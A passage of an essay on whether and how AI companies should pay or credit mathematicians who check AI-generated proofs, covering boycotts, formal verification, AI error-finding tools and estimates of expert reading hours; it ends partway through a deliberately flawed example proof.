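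Mathematicians also enjoy the work. According to an essay in Boston Review, Pierre Deligne, who won the Abel Prize, chose mathematics after learning that "one could earn one's living by playing". Enjoyment may explain why people review proofs for free, but it doesn't show that they should, since Deligne enjoyed mathematics and was still paid for it.

Collas agrees that companies use mathematicians' work without paying for what sustains it, but he would not pay for each correction. He wants the money to go to lasting institutions instead, because the understanding that makes corrections possible is collective and takes years of teaching to maintain. A fee for each correction would pay the person who wrote it but not the department that trained them.

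### Whether published corrections are free to use

A student who learns from a correction on a public website owes its author nothing, and a company that trains a model on the same page could be seen as one more reader. Some mathematicians accept this for their own papers. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), the number theorist Ken Ono says he doesn't mind companies training on research he has shared freely online, but he wants compensation for his commercial books, one of which is covered by Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors. Ono works for the startup Axiom Math and owns shares in it, so he has an interest in AI companies doing well, but many authors would make the same distinction. Under it, companies would not have to pay for a correction posted for free.

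One reply concerns consent. Collas quotes the Leiden Declaration, a June 2026 statement by mathematicians, which objects that companies exploit "access arrangements that were not made with artificial intelligence in mind". That complaint is fair for a forum post from 2012, but it has less force for a correction written in October 2026 by someone who knew that companies train on public text.

A better reply is that if companies pay for private judgements and take public ones for free, a mathematician who finds an error has a financial reason to keep quiet about it and sell the expertise elsewhere. Other readers of the manuscript then get no warning. Companies can pay for corrections without making them private. Project Numina, for example, offered money for proofs that it planned to release to everyone after using them itself. The objection weakens the claim that a company has taken the reviewer's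 property, but companies may still have good reason to pay for corrections that stay public.

### What one correction is worth

A model trains on so much text that removing one correction would probably make no noticeable difference. If a fair payment equals the value a contribution adds, the fee for one correction would be close to zero.

Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues accept that returns on new data diminish when the data is used to estimate a fixed quantity. The typical error in an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of measurements, so one more measurement reduces the error by about 0.5% when there are already 100 and by about 0.005% when there are 10,000. They doubt that machine learning as a whole behaves this way, because more data also lets models take on harder tasks, some of which they cannot begin to learn without many examples. If the harder tasks are also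 more valuable, the return on new data could fall slowly or even rise. The 2018 paper offers this as a conjecture, without measurements, but checking research proofs is the sort of difficult task it describes.

The objection is also mistaken because the value of one correction is not a guide to the value of all of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 reviewers each supply one correction, that the corrections together add $500,000 to a model's value, and that they overlap so much that any 999 would do just as well. Each correction is then worth nothing on its own, and the 1,000 individual values add up to nothing, although the company has gained $500,000. An equal split would give each reviewer $500. A reviewer who bargains alone cannot get any of it, because the company can do without that person's work, but the 1,000 reviewers together could ask for a share. This is the practical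 case for the union that Posner and Weyl propose.

The objection also doesn't match how companies hire. Snorkel offered $20 for a single review, and Mercor's clients pay by the hour for judgements that individually hardly change a model. They pay because they need many such judgements and the people who can supply them expect to be paid.

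## Two cases against payment: refusing the work, and treating it as ordinary scholarship

Both arguments for payment assume that mathematicians should check the companies' proofs, and address only what the companies owe them for it. Some mathematicians want their colleagues to refuse the work, whatever it pays. Others think that a company that publishes a theorem owes its readers no more than any other author does, and that people who check or explain the theorem should earn academic credit.

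### The call to stop collaborating

OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 prompted an early call for refusal. In *Mathematicians need to act*, tasmin (2026), a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), urged mathematicians not to work for AI companies, including by doing unpaid work or checking proofs. The author also asked colleagues to turn down free subscriptions, and partnerships in which a company pays for a project "in order to extract prestige" from it.

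The reasoning resembles a union's. AI companies still need mathematicians to validate proofs, certify write-ups and lend the results some prestige, so mathematicians who withhold these things together have power over the companies. Anyone who supplies them anyway weakens the others, which is why, as tasmin points out, unions punish strike-breakers. The author does not object to AI in mathematics as such. The author imagines a field that has worked on a famous conjecture for 80 years, in which 60% of the members want to try a language model on it. The author might vote against this but would accept the result because the people in the field had decided, whereas in August a company made the decision for them.

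The argument about prestige is that hardly anyone can read a research proof, so a company that wants to impress customers and investors with one needs someone who can read it to vouch for it. In Allison (2026), *As mathematicians grapple with AI, divisions are multiplying*, the computer scientist Joshua Grochow describes the companies' pitch as "we have solved math" and can therefore solve everything. Tim Gowers, who helped verify one of OpenAI's proofs, has written that humans will probably find it very difficult to compete with AI at solving problems, even if the models stop improving. Allison calls that assessment a marketing coup for companies like OpenAI.

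Gowers did not write his verdict for money. OpenAI has given him early access to some models and free use of others but has never paid him, he writes in Gowers (2026), *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*. An unpaid verdict can therefore promote a company as well as a paid one, and perhaps better, since readers have less reason to distrust it. So the marketing objection counts against checking a company's proofs for free just as much as against doing it for a fee, and paying reviewers would not answer it.

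Reviewers also have little control over how long a company benefits from their names. Terence Tao appeared in an OpenAI promotional video in 2026. *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* (Howlett, 2026) reports that a few months later he wrote with mixed feelings about "that infamous advertisement" and thought the situation had become much worse.

The objection about displacement is harder to answer with money. Doctoral students usually learn research by extending a known proof or applying a technique in a new setting, and tasmin observes that these are the problems models now solve best. The essay predicts that talented young people will leave mathematics because they no longer feel they add anything to it. Suppose a professor accepts $5,000 to correct a model's proofs and the corrections improve the next model. The fee pays for the professor's time,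 but a student who finds no post five years later gets none of it. This is the externality argument: the deal between the reviewer and the company harms somebody else, and a higher fee only makes it more attractive to the reviewer. The size of that harm depends on how much reviewers' work improves the models, and one reviewer's share of it is surely small.

### The Association for Human Mathematics

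The position gained an organization in September, when the Association for Human Mathematics (2026) introduced itself as a collective of mathematicians at all career stages that would protect the subject from AI companies. Anyone can join for free. Members publicly promise not to work for AI companies or publish AI-generated text, and can also promise not to use AI in their core mathematical work. By 21 October the association had 1,008 members, 654 of whom had made the extra promise, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026). On its website the association complains that the industry has chosen mathematics to advertise its products. It believes the industry also does wider damage, and writes that "we strive not to be complicit".

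The day after OpenAI's October manuscripts appeared, the communications group of the Association for Human Mathematics wrote that mathematicians had not asked for this work (*Statements*, 2026). The group accused OpenAI of ignoring the Advisory Group's request not to test advanced problems on internal models, called the release of over 700 files "a demonstration of power", and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. The statement contains nothing about money. It was published eight days before the Simons Foundation announced the $15 million programme, so it is not a response to that offer.

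The Association for Human Mathematics also did not mention the programme in November, when it responded to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) urges mathematicians to free their research from dependence on AI models and their owners. It objects that companies now produce proofs for which no human can take responsibility, which was a fair description at the time. The association also wrote that no mathematician could be fully certain the proof was correct, but the outside certification settled that doubt within about a day.

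It is not obvious whether members could accept a Simons grant. They have promised not to work for AI companies, and a foundation is not an AI company, even when two of them provide part of its money. Such a grant is harder to reconcile with the August essay's advice to refuse all gifts and partnerships. An independent foundation addresses the worry that companies will choose their own reviewers, but someone who wants no part in the companies' publicity may still object to a programme that carries the companies' names. Torres (2026), in *No. 031*, a newsletter on AI and science, adds that the companies would help pay for the standards meant to govern their own tools.

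### The Fields medallists' declaration

Far more mathematicians supported a milder text. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a declaration, which Tao (2026) reproduced on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They argue that the race to solve famous problems as a benchmark harms the subject. In their view, solving a problem is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. It used to be a reliable sign of understanding because whoever solved the problem had found new ideas, which others could then spend years simplifying and teaching. When a company rushes to announce a solution, most of that understanding is missing.

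The medallists do not mention payment or call for a boycott, and they expect that AI could speed up genuine mathematical study. But one of their claims supports refusing the work. They write that unless willing mathematicians develop AI-conceived ideas and connect them to the rest of the subject, those ideas "would never become fully alive". If that is right, the companies cannot easily replace the work of mathematicians who refuse. Several signatories drew a different conclusion, however. Martin Hairer joined the group that advises the companies, and Tao's blog later carried an appeal for volunteers to improve OpenAI's manuscripts. The declaration is good evidence that leading mathematicians think the companies are doing harm, but not that they want to stop checking proofs.

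Gowers, a Fields medalist, agreed with much of the declaration but declined to sign it. He argues that mathematicians differ in whether they solve problems to understand a subject or seek understanding to solve problems. He counts himself among the problem-solvers and did not want to tell them that their temperament is wrong. He also worried that the community might split into bitter camps. A boycott would make that more likely, since it works only if people who keep checking proofs face some social penalty.

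### The Caltech letter

Two days before the declaration, mathematicians at Caltech and elsewhere published a letter against a student contest called the Mathathon. Each team would get 40 hours and $20,000 of AI credits to work on an open problem. According to an early version of the contest's web page (Caltech Mathathon, 2026), the organizers expected a hundred teams, which fits the $2 million of credits that Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to supply. They planned to award some prizes at the event and others after "the math community has had time to verify these results". The page listed no fee for whoever did the verifying.

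The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* (2026) has 771 signatories, among them the Fields medallist Peter Scholze. They objected that undergraduates might lack the expertise to check what the models gave them and that the rules did not require anyone to write up the results. They said other mathematicians would have to do this work in the following weeks and months, and described it as "uncompensated, uncredited, and unacknowledged". People who want the companies to pay make the same complaint, but the signatories asked for the event to stop. Paying reviewers would have met only part of their case, because they also thought that the contest gave the companies more leverage over mathematics and could damage the reputations of the students who took part.

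OpenAI withdrew its sponsorship the next day. 凤凰网's *OpenAI退出数学活动赞助，此前被批抢功制造“垃圾数学”* (2026), relaying a Business Insider report, quotes OpenAI's Dan Roberts as acknowledging that fast progress in AI mathematics was disruptive and saying the company wanted more contact with mathematicians. The timing suggests that the letter had an effect, but OpenAI was also under pressure that week from a dispute over whether mathematicians' chats had helped its model solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

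The student organizers replied that they had not meant to cause such an uproar and wanted to give young people some hope at a confusing time. Learning Curve's *How a Student-Led AI Math Contest Became a Lightning Rod*, a podcast episode about the dispute, links to a page for the contest under a new name, the Caltech x SAIR Mathathon. The contest seems to have lost a sponsor because of the letter, but the signatories did not get the immediate suspension they wanted.

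### What happens to the proofs if mathematicians refuse

The manuscripts are already public, so if a mathematician refuses to check them, other people may rely on any errors they contain. The October manuscripts needed corrections within days, and more than half had no computer check of their main result. If the few specialists who could spot the next wrong lemma refuse to look, a doctoral student may build a thesis chapter on it. That would hurt the student more than OpenAI, because the company got most of its publicity on the day of the announcement.

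Refusal also passes the work to others. On 24 October, 17 days after the association urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, Tao's blog announced a public repository where mathematicians could annotate and revise the October manuscripts. Volunteers would add missing citations and clarify proofs, according to Torres. If only five people in the world can judge a manuscript and three refuse, the other two have more to read. Those two may well be the ones in the weakest position, who need the money or a line on their CV.

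A boycott would have to be nearly complete to stop this, and the association has only 1,008 members, while nearly 8,000 people endorsed the declaration. The companies can also hire mathematicians. Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was joining OpenAI a few hours after he received a Fields Medal in July, though Allison reports that he planned to work on safety. Reviewers also have less leverage when a model formalizes its own proofs, as OpenAI's did in August. Certifying the Riemann proof still required people outside Anthropic, but only a handful, and Anthropic would have noticed their refusal much sooner than a refusal by a thousand specialists in other subjects.

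So far, public protest has influenced OpenAI more visibly than any shortage of reviewers has, since both its approach to outside advisers and its $5 million pledge followed public criticism. Only people willing to take the money will gain from the pledge.

None of this need trouble someone who refuses on grounds of conscience. A pacifist can turn down a job in an arms factory knowing that someone else will accept it. The harm to later readers is a more serious problem for this position, because the student with the faulty thesis chapter has done nothing wrong. A mathematician can limit this harm by posting a public warning about any error they happen to find, while refusing to certify, polish or endorse the rest. The warning protects other readers and gives the company nothing to advertise, though the company can still use it to correct the manuscript, and possibly the model.

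### Theorems as a public good

The opposite case against payment starts from the purpose of mathematics. In *AI and Mathematics* (2026), an essay on the mathematicians' blog Proofs and Prompts, Oxford professor András Juhász argues that the goal is to advance public knowledge and understanding, not to give researchers a rewarding journey. He asks readers to imagine cancer researchers who could find a cure in a few weeks with AI but declined because they valued the insight they gained from running experiments by hand more. Some mathematicians would keep AI away from certain problems. In his view, if those problems don't matter to the public, it is hard to explain why the public should pay anyone to work on them, and if they do matter, excluding AI delays something useful. Juhász thinks they do matter, and mentions that topological data analysis and the theory of partial differential equations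 have both been used in cancer research.

Juhász was answering people who want to ban or restrict AI in mathematics, but his argument extends to reviewers' pay. A readable proof that anyone may study and generalize benefits the field, wherever it came from. Universities employ mathematicians to advance knowledge, and reading important new proofs is part of that. Academics have long refereed papers from corporate laboratories without charging the laboratories. Nobody has to read any particular manuscript, so those who do presumably expect to learn something from it.

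Sinclair (2026) argues in *Free Inquiry in Mathematics* that people need no permission from corporations or a class of caretakers to pursue their curiosity, and that expertise gives mathematicians "no title to the territory". On this view, mathematicians cannot treat an open problem as theirs and charge a company for having solved it.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, even sees an advantage in the extra reading. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he grants that it may take many mathematicians to interpret what an AI system produces, but thinks this could force them to decide what is worth understanding. His employer would be among the companies asked to pay them. Still, his point has some merit for the October release, since nobody needs to understand all 719 remaining manuscripts.

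These arguments are strong against a ban on AI and against any claim to own a problem, but weaker against payment. A careful check of a proof is as much a public good as the proof itself, in the economists' sense that nobody can be kept from using it and one person's use leaves just as much for others. People tend to supply too little of such goods voluntarily, which is the usual reason for funding them. Accepting a gift can also cost the recipient money, and archives often ask people who donate papers to help pay for cataloguing them.

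The comparison with medicine is also awkward for Juhász's argument. A company that develops a promising drug normally pays for the trials that test whether it works, and doctors don't run them in their spare time as a duty to science. Sinclair says humanity needs experts and guides, and that image also allows for payment, since a mountain guide can charge for their work without owning the mountain.

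The precedent of corporate laboratories is a better argument. But their researchers could explain their own papers and often refereed other people's, so the exchange among colleagues still worked. That exchange does not work in the same way when a model produces hundreds of manuscripts in one release and outsiders cannot question it.

### Academic credit as the reward

If reading AI-generated proofs is ordinary scholarship, universities should at least reward it as scholarship, and they mostly don't. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc at LMU in Munich, makes this criticism in the second of the two responses that Proofs and Prompts published. He isn't surprised that companies and mathematicians have different goals ("Well, of course"). He objects that departments count papers and judge postdocs by publication lists, then blame machines for being very good at producing output. He thinks the medallists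 wasted a chance to change this.

The mathematicians who met at Harvard in October 2026 took up that task. Harvard CMSA states that theorem production has been the main measure of achievement for decades. It recommends that departments put less weight on who first proved a result, particularly where an AI tool can now find the argument with little work. The participants list other contributions that should count in hiring and promotion, including formalization, the upkeep of shared projects, and exposition that simplifies an argument. They single out turning a verified AI-generated proof of a significant result into readable mathematics. They also suggest naming each person's role in a large project, as laboratory sciences do, with validation as one of the roles.

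Suppose a postdoc spends six months turning one of the 170-page October manuscripts into a clear 40-page paper. Under the old habits, a hiring committee might ask what new result she had proved, and she would have none. Under the Harvard proposals, the committee's written criteria would include such work, and her referees would describe it in their letters. The participants also want later papers to cite whichever source will help the reader most. Those papers would then cite hers rather than OpenAI's manuscript, and a committee could count the citations as evidence of her paper's value.

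The proposals work better for people who explain proofs than for people who refute them. A validator can be named on a paper that turns out to be right. If the postdoc finds after two months that the proof fails on page 90, there may be no paper to name her on, although she has saved everyone else those two months. Someone has to record the finding in a form that committees will recognize. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, proposes a website that might help, where mathematicians openly discuss, correct, attribute and eventually validate AI-generated results. A dated, signed refutation on such a site would be easy to cite, but its value in a job application would still depend on whether committees took it seriously.

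Credit is also slow to arrive. Checking proofs won't help a researcher's career much until departments rewrite their criteria and hiring committees follow them. A researcher who spends six months on this work now is betting that both will happen before their next application.

The larger difficulty is that credit doesn't provide an income. A salaried professor can wait for it to lead to a promotion, but a postdoc between contracts has to pay rent in the meantime. Credit is worth even less to a retired specialist, or to someone who has left academia but remains one of the few people able to judge a certain kind of proof. Harvard CMSA does not suggest that recognition is enough, and asks universities and funding agencies to prioritize funding for students and early-career mathematicians.

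Even where credit works well, universities still pay for the work. If a department rewards its staff more for checking and explaining AI-generated proofs, they will spend more of their salaried time on it and less on their own research and students. A company that publishes another 700 manuscripts would then find more willing readers and pay them nothing.

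## How much expert checking remains once computers check proofs

Paying and crediting reviewers matters only if they still have a lot to check, and proof assistants are doing more of the checking. In May 2026 Meta claimed in a paper to have formalized 26 mathematics textbooks, but Quanta Magazine reports that the paper was full of errors. By November the startup Axiom Math had formalized the Weil conjectures and the Stacks Project, a huge open-source textbook of algebraic geometry, and independent experts were satisfied. Helfgott's 500-page proof about sums of three primes also had a formal version by then. Kevin Buzzard, a formalization expert at Imperial College London, expects that computers will soon formalize new research "on the fly".

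If computers check proofs, nobody will need to pay a specialist to look for false steps. Someone will still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, search the earlier literature and explain the argument. How much paid work remains depends on how long those jobs take and how many of them AI can do.

### The limit on expert audits

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, argue that free proof checking moves the bottleneck without removing it. Kallel is a strategic consultant and El Louadi works at a management institute in Tunis. They describe the problem with three quantities:

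- g is the cost of generating one certified claim, meaning a theorem whose proof a kernel has accepted.
- a is the cost of a competent expert audit of one claim, measured here in hours.
- H is the number of expert reading hours available in a subfield over some period.

In that period, a company with budget B can produce up to B/g claims, where g is the cost of generating one. The subfield can audit at most H/a, where H is the hours its specialists can spare and a is the hours each audit takes. Suppose, with invented figures, that five specialists can each spare 16 hours a month and an audit takes 8 hours. Together they have 80 hours, enough to audit ten claims a month. A company that spends $10,000 a month at $200 per claim produces 50, so the backlog grows by 40 every month. If g halves, the company produces 100 claims a month, but the specialists can still audit only ten.

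Kallel and El Louadi put g at under $2,000 per problem for the ten results of August 2026. It was probably much lower, because OpenAI said that finding all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000, or about $200 each. That figure excludes the cost of writing and formalizing the manuscripts, and of any problems the model failed to solve.

Kallel and El Louadi argue that nothing pushes *a* towards zero in the same way, and that *H* hardly grows, because few people can audit a claim in a given subfield and nobody pays them to do it. Automation also removes a check that readers used to make in passing. Someone who reads a proof line by line has to understand the objects in it, and is likely to notice if the theorem is about the wrong ones. Once a kernel checks the proof, auditing the statement becomes a separate job that somebody has to volunteer for. They want journals to require this audit and record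 who did it, and institutions to pay for it where they can.

### What shrank by a factor of 379

Kallel and El Louadi measured the Lean files that OpenAI published in August to find out how much an auditor has to read. The proofs took up 20.6 megabytes, 379 times as much as the formal statements, which OpenAI had put in separate files totaling 55.6 kilobytes. An auditor who trusts the kernel can skip the proofs and read just the statements, about 0.26% of the code.

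The expertise required did not shrink nearly as much. The statement files contain 38 theorem statements and 218 definitions that OpenAI wrote for the purpose, although Mathlib has standard versions of many such notions. An auditor has to compare each of these definitions with the usual meaning of the term. The file on Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns groups and the operator algebras built from them, is 223 lines long and has 22 such definitions. The right person could read it in an afternoon, but certifying that it expresses the conjecture would take a specialist in von Neumann algebras who reads Lean fluently and is willing to spend days on another organization's claim. OpenAI's own records listed the files as "agent-reviewed", meaning that an AI system had reviewed them.

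Careful human projects also produce statements that are slightly off. In the Kepler project, Hales bounded the density of a packing inside a ball of radius r by π/√18 + c/r. Kallel and El Louadi recount that a reader named Scharf noticed in 2017 that Hales's c depends on the packing, whereas the intended theorem has one constant c for all packings. The slip does little harm, since c/r still shrinks to zero for each packing as r grows. But a kernel could not have detected it, because both versions are legitimate statements.

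Kallel and El Louadi think no program can ever take over this audit completely. A program can compare two formal statements, but to compare a formal statement with an informal question, it first needs a formal version of the question. Someone has to judge whether that version is faithful. They take this point from the philosopher James Fetzer, who made it about computer programs in 1988.

The argument is convincing, but it shows only that a is above zero, and a could still fall a long way. For example, if Mathlib has a definition, a company could prove in Lean that its private version is equivalent, so the auditor would no longer need to read the private version. Formal libraries are also growing quickly, so more statements could become as short as the nine lines on the zeta function. Kallel and El Louadi themselves recommend using library definitions and acknowledge that their fixed supply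 of experts is an assumption about the next few years.

Their main example of the shortage is a dispute about the Connes result. Within a day of the August release, a critique claimed that OpenAI's groups fail one of the conjecture's conditions. An OpenAI mathematician rebutted it, other commentators found an apparent error in it, and people began to doubt that the critic's institution existed. Four weeks later, no specialist had read the 223 lines and given a public verdict, and some participants were asking language models who was right.

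By Kallel and El Louadi's own account, though, the formal statement includes the disputed condition and defines it in the standard way. Since the kernel had accepted the proof, the critique could be right about the formal theorem only if some other definition was faulty. One competent auditor could probably have settled that in a few days. The episode is therefore a good argument for commissioning an audit before release, but weaker evidence that nobody was able to do one.

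### What reviewers found in the August results

Other people did review the August papers. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examine 18 assessments of the ten results, one to three for each. They report that no confirmed substantive error in a main result remains in these assessments. That is reassuring, but some reviewers reconstructed arguments while others looked mainly at structure and exposition. Despite the title, the project also accepts reports that an AI model led and a person then checked and adopted, and the Sienickis leave a report unclassified if its record does not show how much AI contributed.

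The paper on Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which is about convex shapes, raised the most doubts. Neither of its two reviewers confirmed an error, but one asked for a major revision because several steps were too compressed to verify independently. The theorem has a formal proof, so it is true if the formal statement is faithful, but the reviewer could not follow from the paper why it is true. The reviewers of the paper on lower bounds for the permanent, a quantity computed from a matrix, accepted the mathematics. They wanted the paper to separate its new constructions from the established methods it used, a distinction that a kernel cannot check.

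Reviewers make mistakes too. An early assessment of the paper on quantum parallel repetition reported that OpenAI had a condition backwards. The manuscript has a bar over one symbol, which turns the probability of success into the probability of failure, and the software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped the bar. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, but the project withdrew it once someone looked at the typeset page. Someone has to check the corrections as well as the proofs.

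Mathematicians did some of the checking in the course of their own research, at no extra cost. The mathematician Zhou, with AI assistance, independently found a pair of groups that disproves Connes's conjecture. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that OpenAI's theorem claims an infinite family, so Zhou's pair confirms that the conjecture is false but does not confirm the stronger result. Song proved a stronger version of OpenAI's August result on the closest vector problem, and this implies the original if the two papers use the same definitions. Results get this kind of checking mainly when other mathematicians want to build on them.

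### The sign error in the October manuscripts

OpenAI formalized all ten August results but fewer than half of the October ones. A day after releasing the October manuscripts, it withdrew three that had no formal proof, which shows that errors can go undetected without one. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a single sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on.

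凤凰网 reports that the proof had +1 where it should have had −1. This made a certain count come to zero, and the proof then applied a theorem that requires the count to be zero. With the right sign the count was not zero, so the theorem did not apply. As an example with invented numbers, if the rest of the count is −1, adding +1 gives 0, while adding −1 gives −2. The sign error alone is enough to make the proof fail. One of the two dependent manuscripts was about the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, for products of K3 surfaces.

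凤凰网 describes the error without naming who found it, so the case doesn't show whether human readers or AI reviewers are better at finding such mistakes. Lean's kernel would have caught it, because to apply the theorem in Lean, the model would have had to prove that the count was zero, which it could not have done under the paper's convention.

OpenAI's revisions to 14 other manuscripts included repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and an updated citation, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. Full formalization would have exposed the faulty proofs and any hidden assumptions. It would not have found the outdated citation, and it could have accepted a statement that was true but was not the intended one. A company spokesperson called the process iterative and said OpenAI fixes errors promptly or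 withdraws the paper if it cannot.

### Technical debt

Technical debt is a programmers' term for the extra work created later by a shortcut that saves time now. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, a guest essay on Terence Tao's blog, Cohn (2026) applies the idea to proofs, warning that people who produce AI solutions without verifying them can irresponsibly shift a great deal of work onto other mathematicians. He also argues that users of mathematics can't just ask for answers and do without the reasons, because people who lack crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to know.

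Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, count unchecked work as a debt only when someone uses it in a later claim or decision. By that definition, the two October papers that reused the faulty construction had incurred a debt before anyone outside OpenAI saw them. The definition suggests that reviewers should start with results that other work depends on, and could leave many of the others unchecked.

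Many mathematicians seem to be leaving the October papers alone. In a November post in *Blog posts from 2026* (2026), a set theorist wrote that most people they had talked to were in no particular rush to read them. This is one person's impression, but it matters for the model because H depends on willingness as well as ability. A low H is less worrying if nobody is using the results.

Tao uses a different metaphor, "proof indigestion", and divides solving a problem into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, having other mathematicians accept it, and working it into the standard theory that textbooks teach. He considers the last stage the slowest, the most valuable and the least suited to AI. He would treat a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it.

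Much of the disagreement about how much work remains comes from this choice of standard. If someone only needs to know that a theorem is true, experts have little left to do after a formal proof except the statement audit. By Tao's standard, formal checking speeds up one of five stages, and the backlog moves to the next stage.

### Whether AI can take over the reviewing

AI can also read proofs that nobody has formalized. The most detailed test of this is *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026). The Stanford team wanted a filter that rejects as many wrong proofs as possible but very few correct ones, because correct solutions to hard problems are rare and valuable.

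Their system divides the job between two AI components, on the idea that confirming a specific error is easier than finding one in a long argument. The proposer searches the whole proof for errors, then searches successively smaller parts with the full proof still in view. This finds many errors but also produces false alarms. The validator then takes one alleged error at a time and judges 16 times whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. If enough of those judgements confirm any single error, the system rejects the proof.

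The researchers compared this with voting, in which a model judges the whole proof 16 times. They tested both methods on Putnam competition problems, a collection called Hard2Verify, and research problems from First Proof. The table shows the share of wrong proofs each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of the correct ones. All three columns show results with gpt-oss-120b.

| Problems | Voting | Proposer and validator | With a specially trained validator |
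|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| First Proof research problems | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

Across the tests, the system cut the number of wrong proofs humans would have to read by 46% on average compared with the baselines, and by 57% with the trained validator. On research problems, even the trained validator let through about 38 of every 100 wrong proofs.

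Current AI can do better than these figures, because Nie and colleagues used weak models to imitate problems that are too hard for the reviewer. But the figures are optimistic in another way, because the researchers set the rejection threshold using the same correct proofs on which they reported the results. Someone with new problems has to choose a threshold in advance and might reject more correct proofs than intended.

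How much time such a filter saves depends heavily on how many of the proofs are wrong. Let p be the share of proofs that are correct, r the share of wrong proofs that the filter rejects, and f the share of correct proofs that it rejects by mistake. For each correct proof that gets through, a human has to read

1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p(1 − f))

proofs on average. Suppose only 10% of the proofs are correct. Without a filter, an expert reads ten proofs to find one correct one. With the trained validator's results on research problems, where r is 62.3% and f is at most 5%, the expert reads about 4.6. If 95% of the proofs are correct, the filter only reduces the number from 1.05 to 1.02.

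The October manuscripts are probably closer to the second case. OpenAI had already sorted through about 4,000 problems, and it withdrew only three of the 722 manuscripts within the first day. A filter would help a company decide which attempts to publish, but it wouldn't save much reading afterwards, because most of the papers left to read would have correct main results.

A list of specific errors would help readers more. Nie and colleagues ran their system with stronger models on 11 OpenAI preprints that each claimed to solve a central problem in some area. The system found nontrivial mistakes in all 11, and human experts confirmed them, although the main conclusions held after revision. In a paper on the Manin constant conjecture in number theory, it found a mistake that human readers and 12 rounds of other AI review had missed. These results are strong evidence that AI can do much of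 the searching for errors, and they make it likely that many of the October manuscripts still contain mistakes. Experts still had to confirm the findings, and the time they save depends on how many false alarms they have to dismiss.

Some mathematicians already work this way. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) describes asking two or three other models what is wrong with a promising argument, then reading it critically himself. He finds their objections often save him time, but he does not take their agreement to mean the argument is correct, because the models' errors are not independent. The Stanford tests support his caution, since additional votes by one model stopped improving the results after a certain number.

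Tao thinks journals could use AI to screen out papers with inadequate verification, missing attribution or incoherent writing. He does not believe they can do without human referees, because a result has to win acceptance from other mathematicians, and passing a filter does not achieve that. A better model would not change this argument, though it could leave referees with much less to do.

### An estimate of the reading hours

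Nobody has measured how long a full review of the October manuscripts would take, so this estimate is rough. If each of the 719 remaining manuscripts needs 40 hours of expert reading, the total is 28,760 hours, or about 16 years of work for one person at 1,800 hours a year. If 300 of them have a formal proof and need only 8 hours each, the total falls to 19,160 hours, or about 10.6 years.

| Assumption | Hours | Working years |
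|---|---|---|
| All 719 manuscripts need 40 hours | 28,760 | 16.0 |
| 300 need 8 hours, 419 need 40 | 19,160 | 10.6 |
| 300 need 8 hours, 419 need 80 | 35,920 | 20.0 |
| All 719 have formal proofs and need 8 hours | 5,752 | 3.2 |
| Experts read only 30 manuscripts, at 40 hours each | 1,200 | 0.7 |

The time needed to check manuscripts without a formal proof has the largest effect on the total hours. In the second row, these manuscripts account for 87% of the hours, and each further manuscript that OpenAI formalizes saves 32 hours. The figure of 40 hours per manuscript is a guess. It allows five pages an hour for a 200-page manuscript, which is quick for unfamiliar research mathematics, but a short paper in a familiar area would take less than 40 hours.

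The 8 hours are also a guess, for a statement audit and a brief look at the literature. They would be generous for a nine-line statement and too few for the Connes file, which Kallel and El Louadi thought would take days. They leave no time for understanding the proof, so they would not satisfy Tao. The calculation also assumes that the 300 formalized results are in 300 different manuscripts and one reader per paper is enough. A second referee for every paper would double the total.

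The amount of expert checking depends just as much on how many manuscripts are worth reading. If experts read only the 30 most important ones, one person could finish in about eight months.

Even 28,760 hours is modest for the whole profession, since 719 mathematicians could do the work in a week each, but each manuscript needs a checker who knows its subfield. Suppose 20 of the manuscripts belong to a subfield where only four people can judge them, and each can spare 10 hours a month. At 40 hours per manuscript, they would need 20 months. If OpenAI formalized all 20 and each audit took 8 hours, they would need four months.

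## How a reviewer's correction becomes training data

A mathematician may spend 40 hours checking a manuscript and write only a few lines about where the proof fails, why, and perhaps how to repair it. An AI company can pay someone to write those lines, collect them from a conversation with its own product, or copy them from a public website. It can then train a model on them in several ways, each using a different part of what the reviewer wrote.

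The example here is an invented proof with one wrong step. The theorem is that the product P of any four consecutive whole numbers is divisible by 24.

1. One of the four numbers is a multiple of 4, so P is divisible by 4.
2. At least one of them is even and at least one is a multiple of 3, so P is divisible by 6.
3. Any number divisible by both 4 and 6 is divisible by 4 × 6 = 24.
4. Therefore P is divisible by 24.

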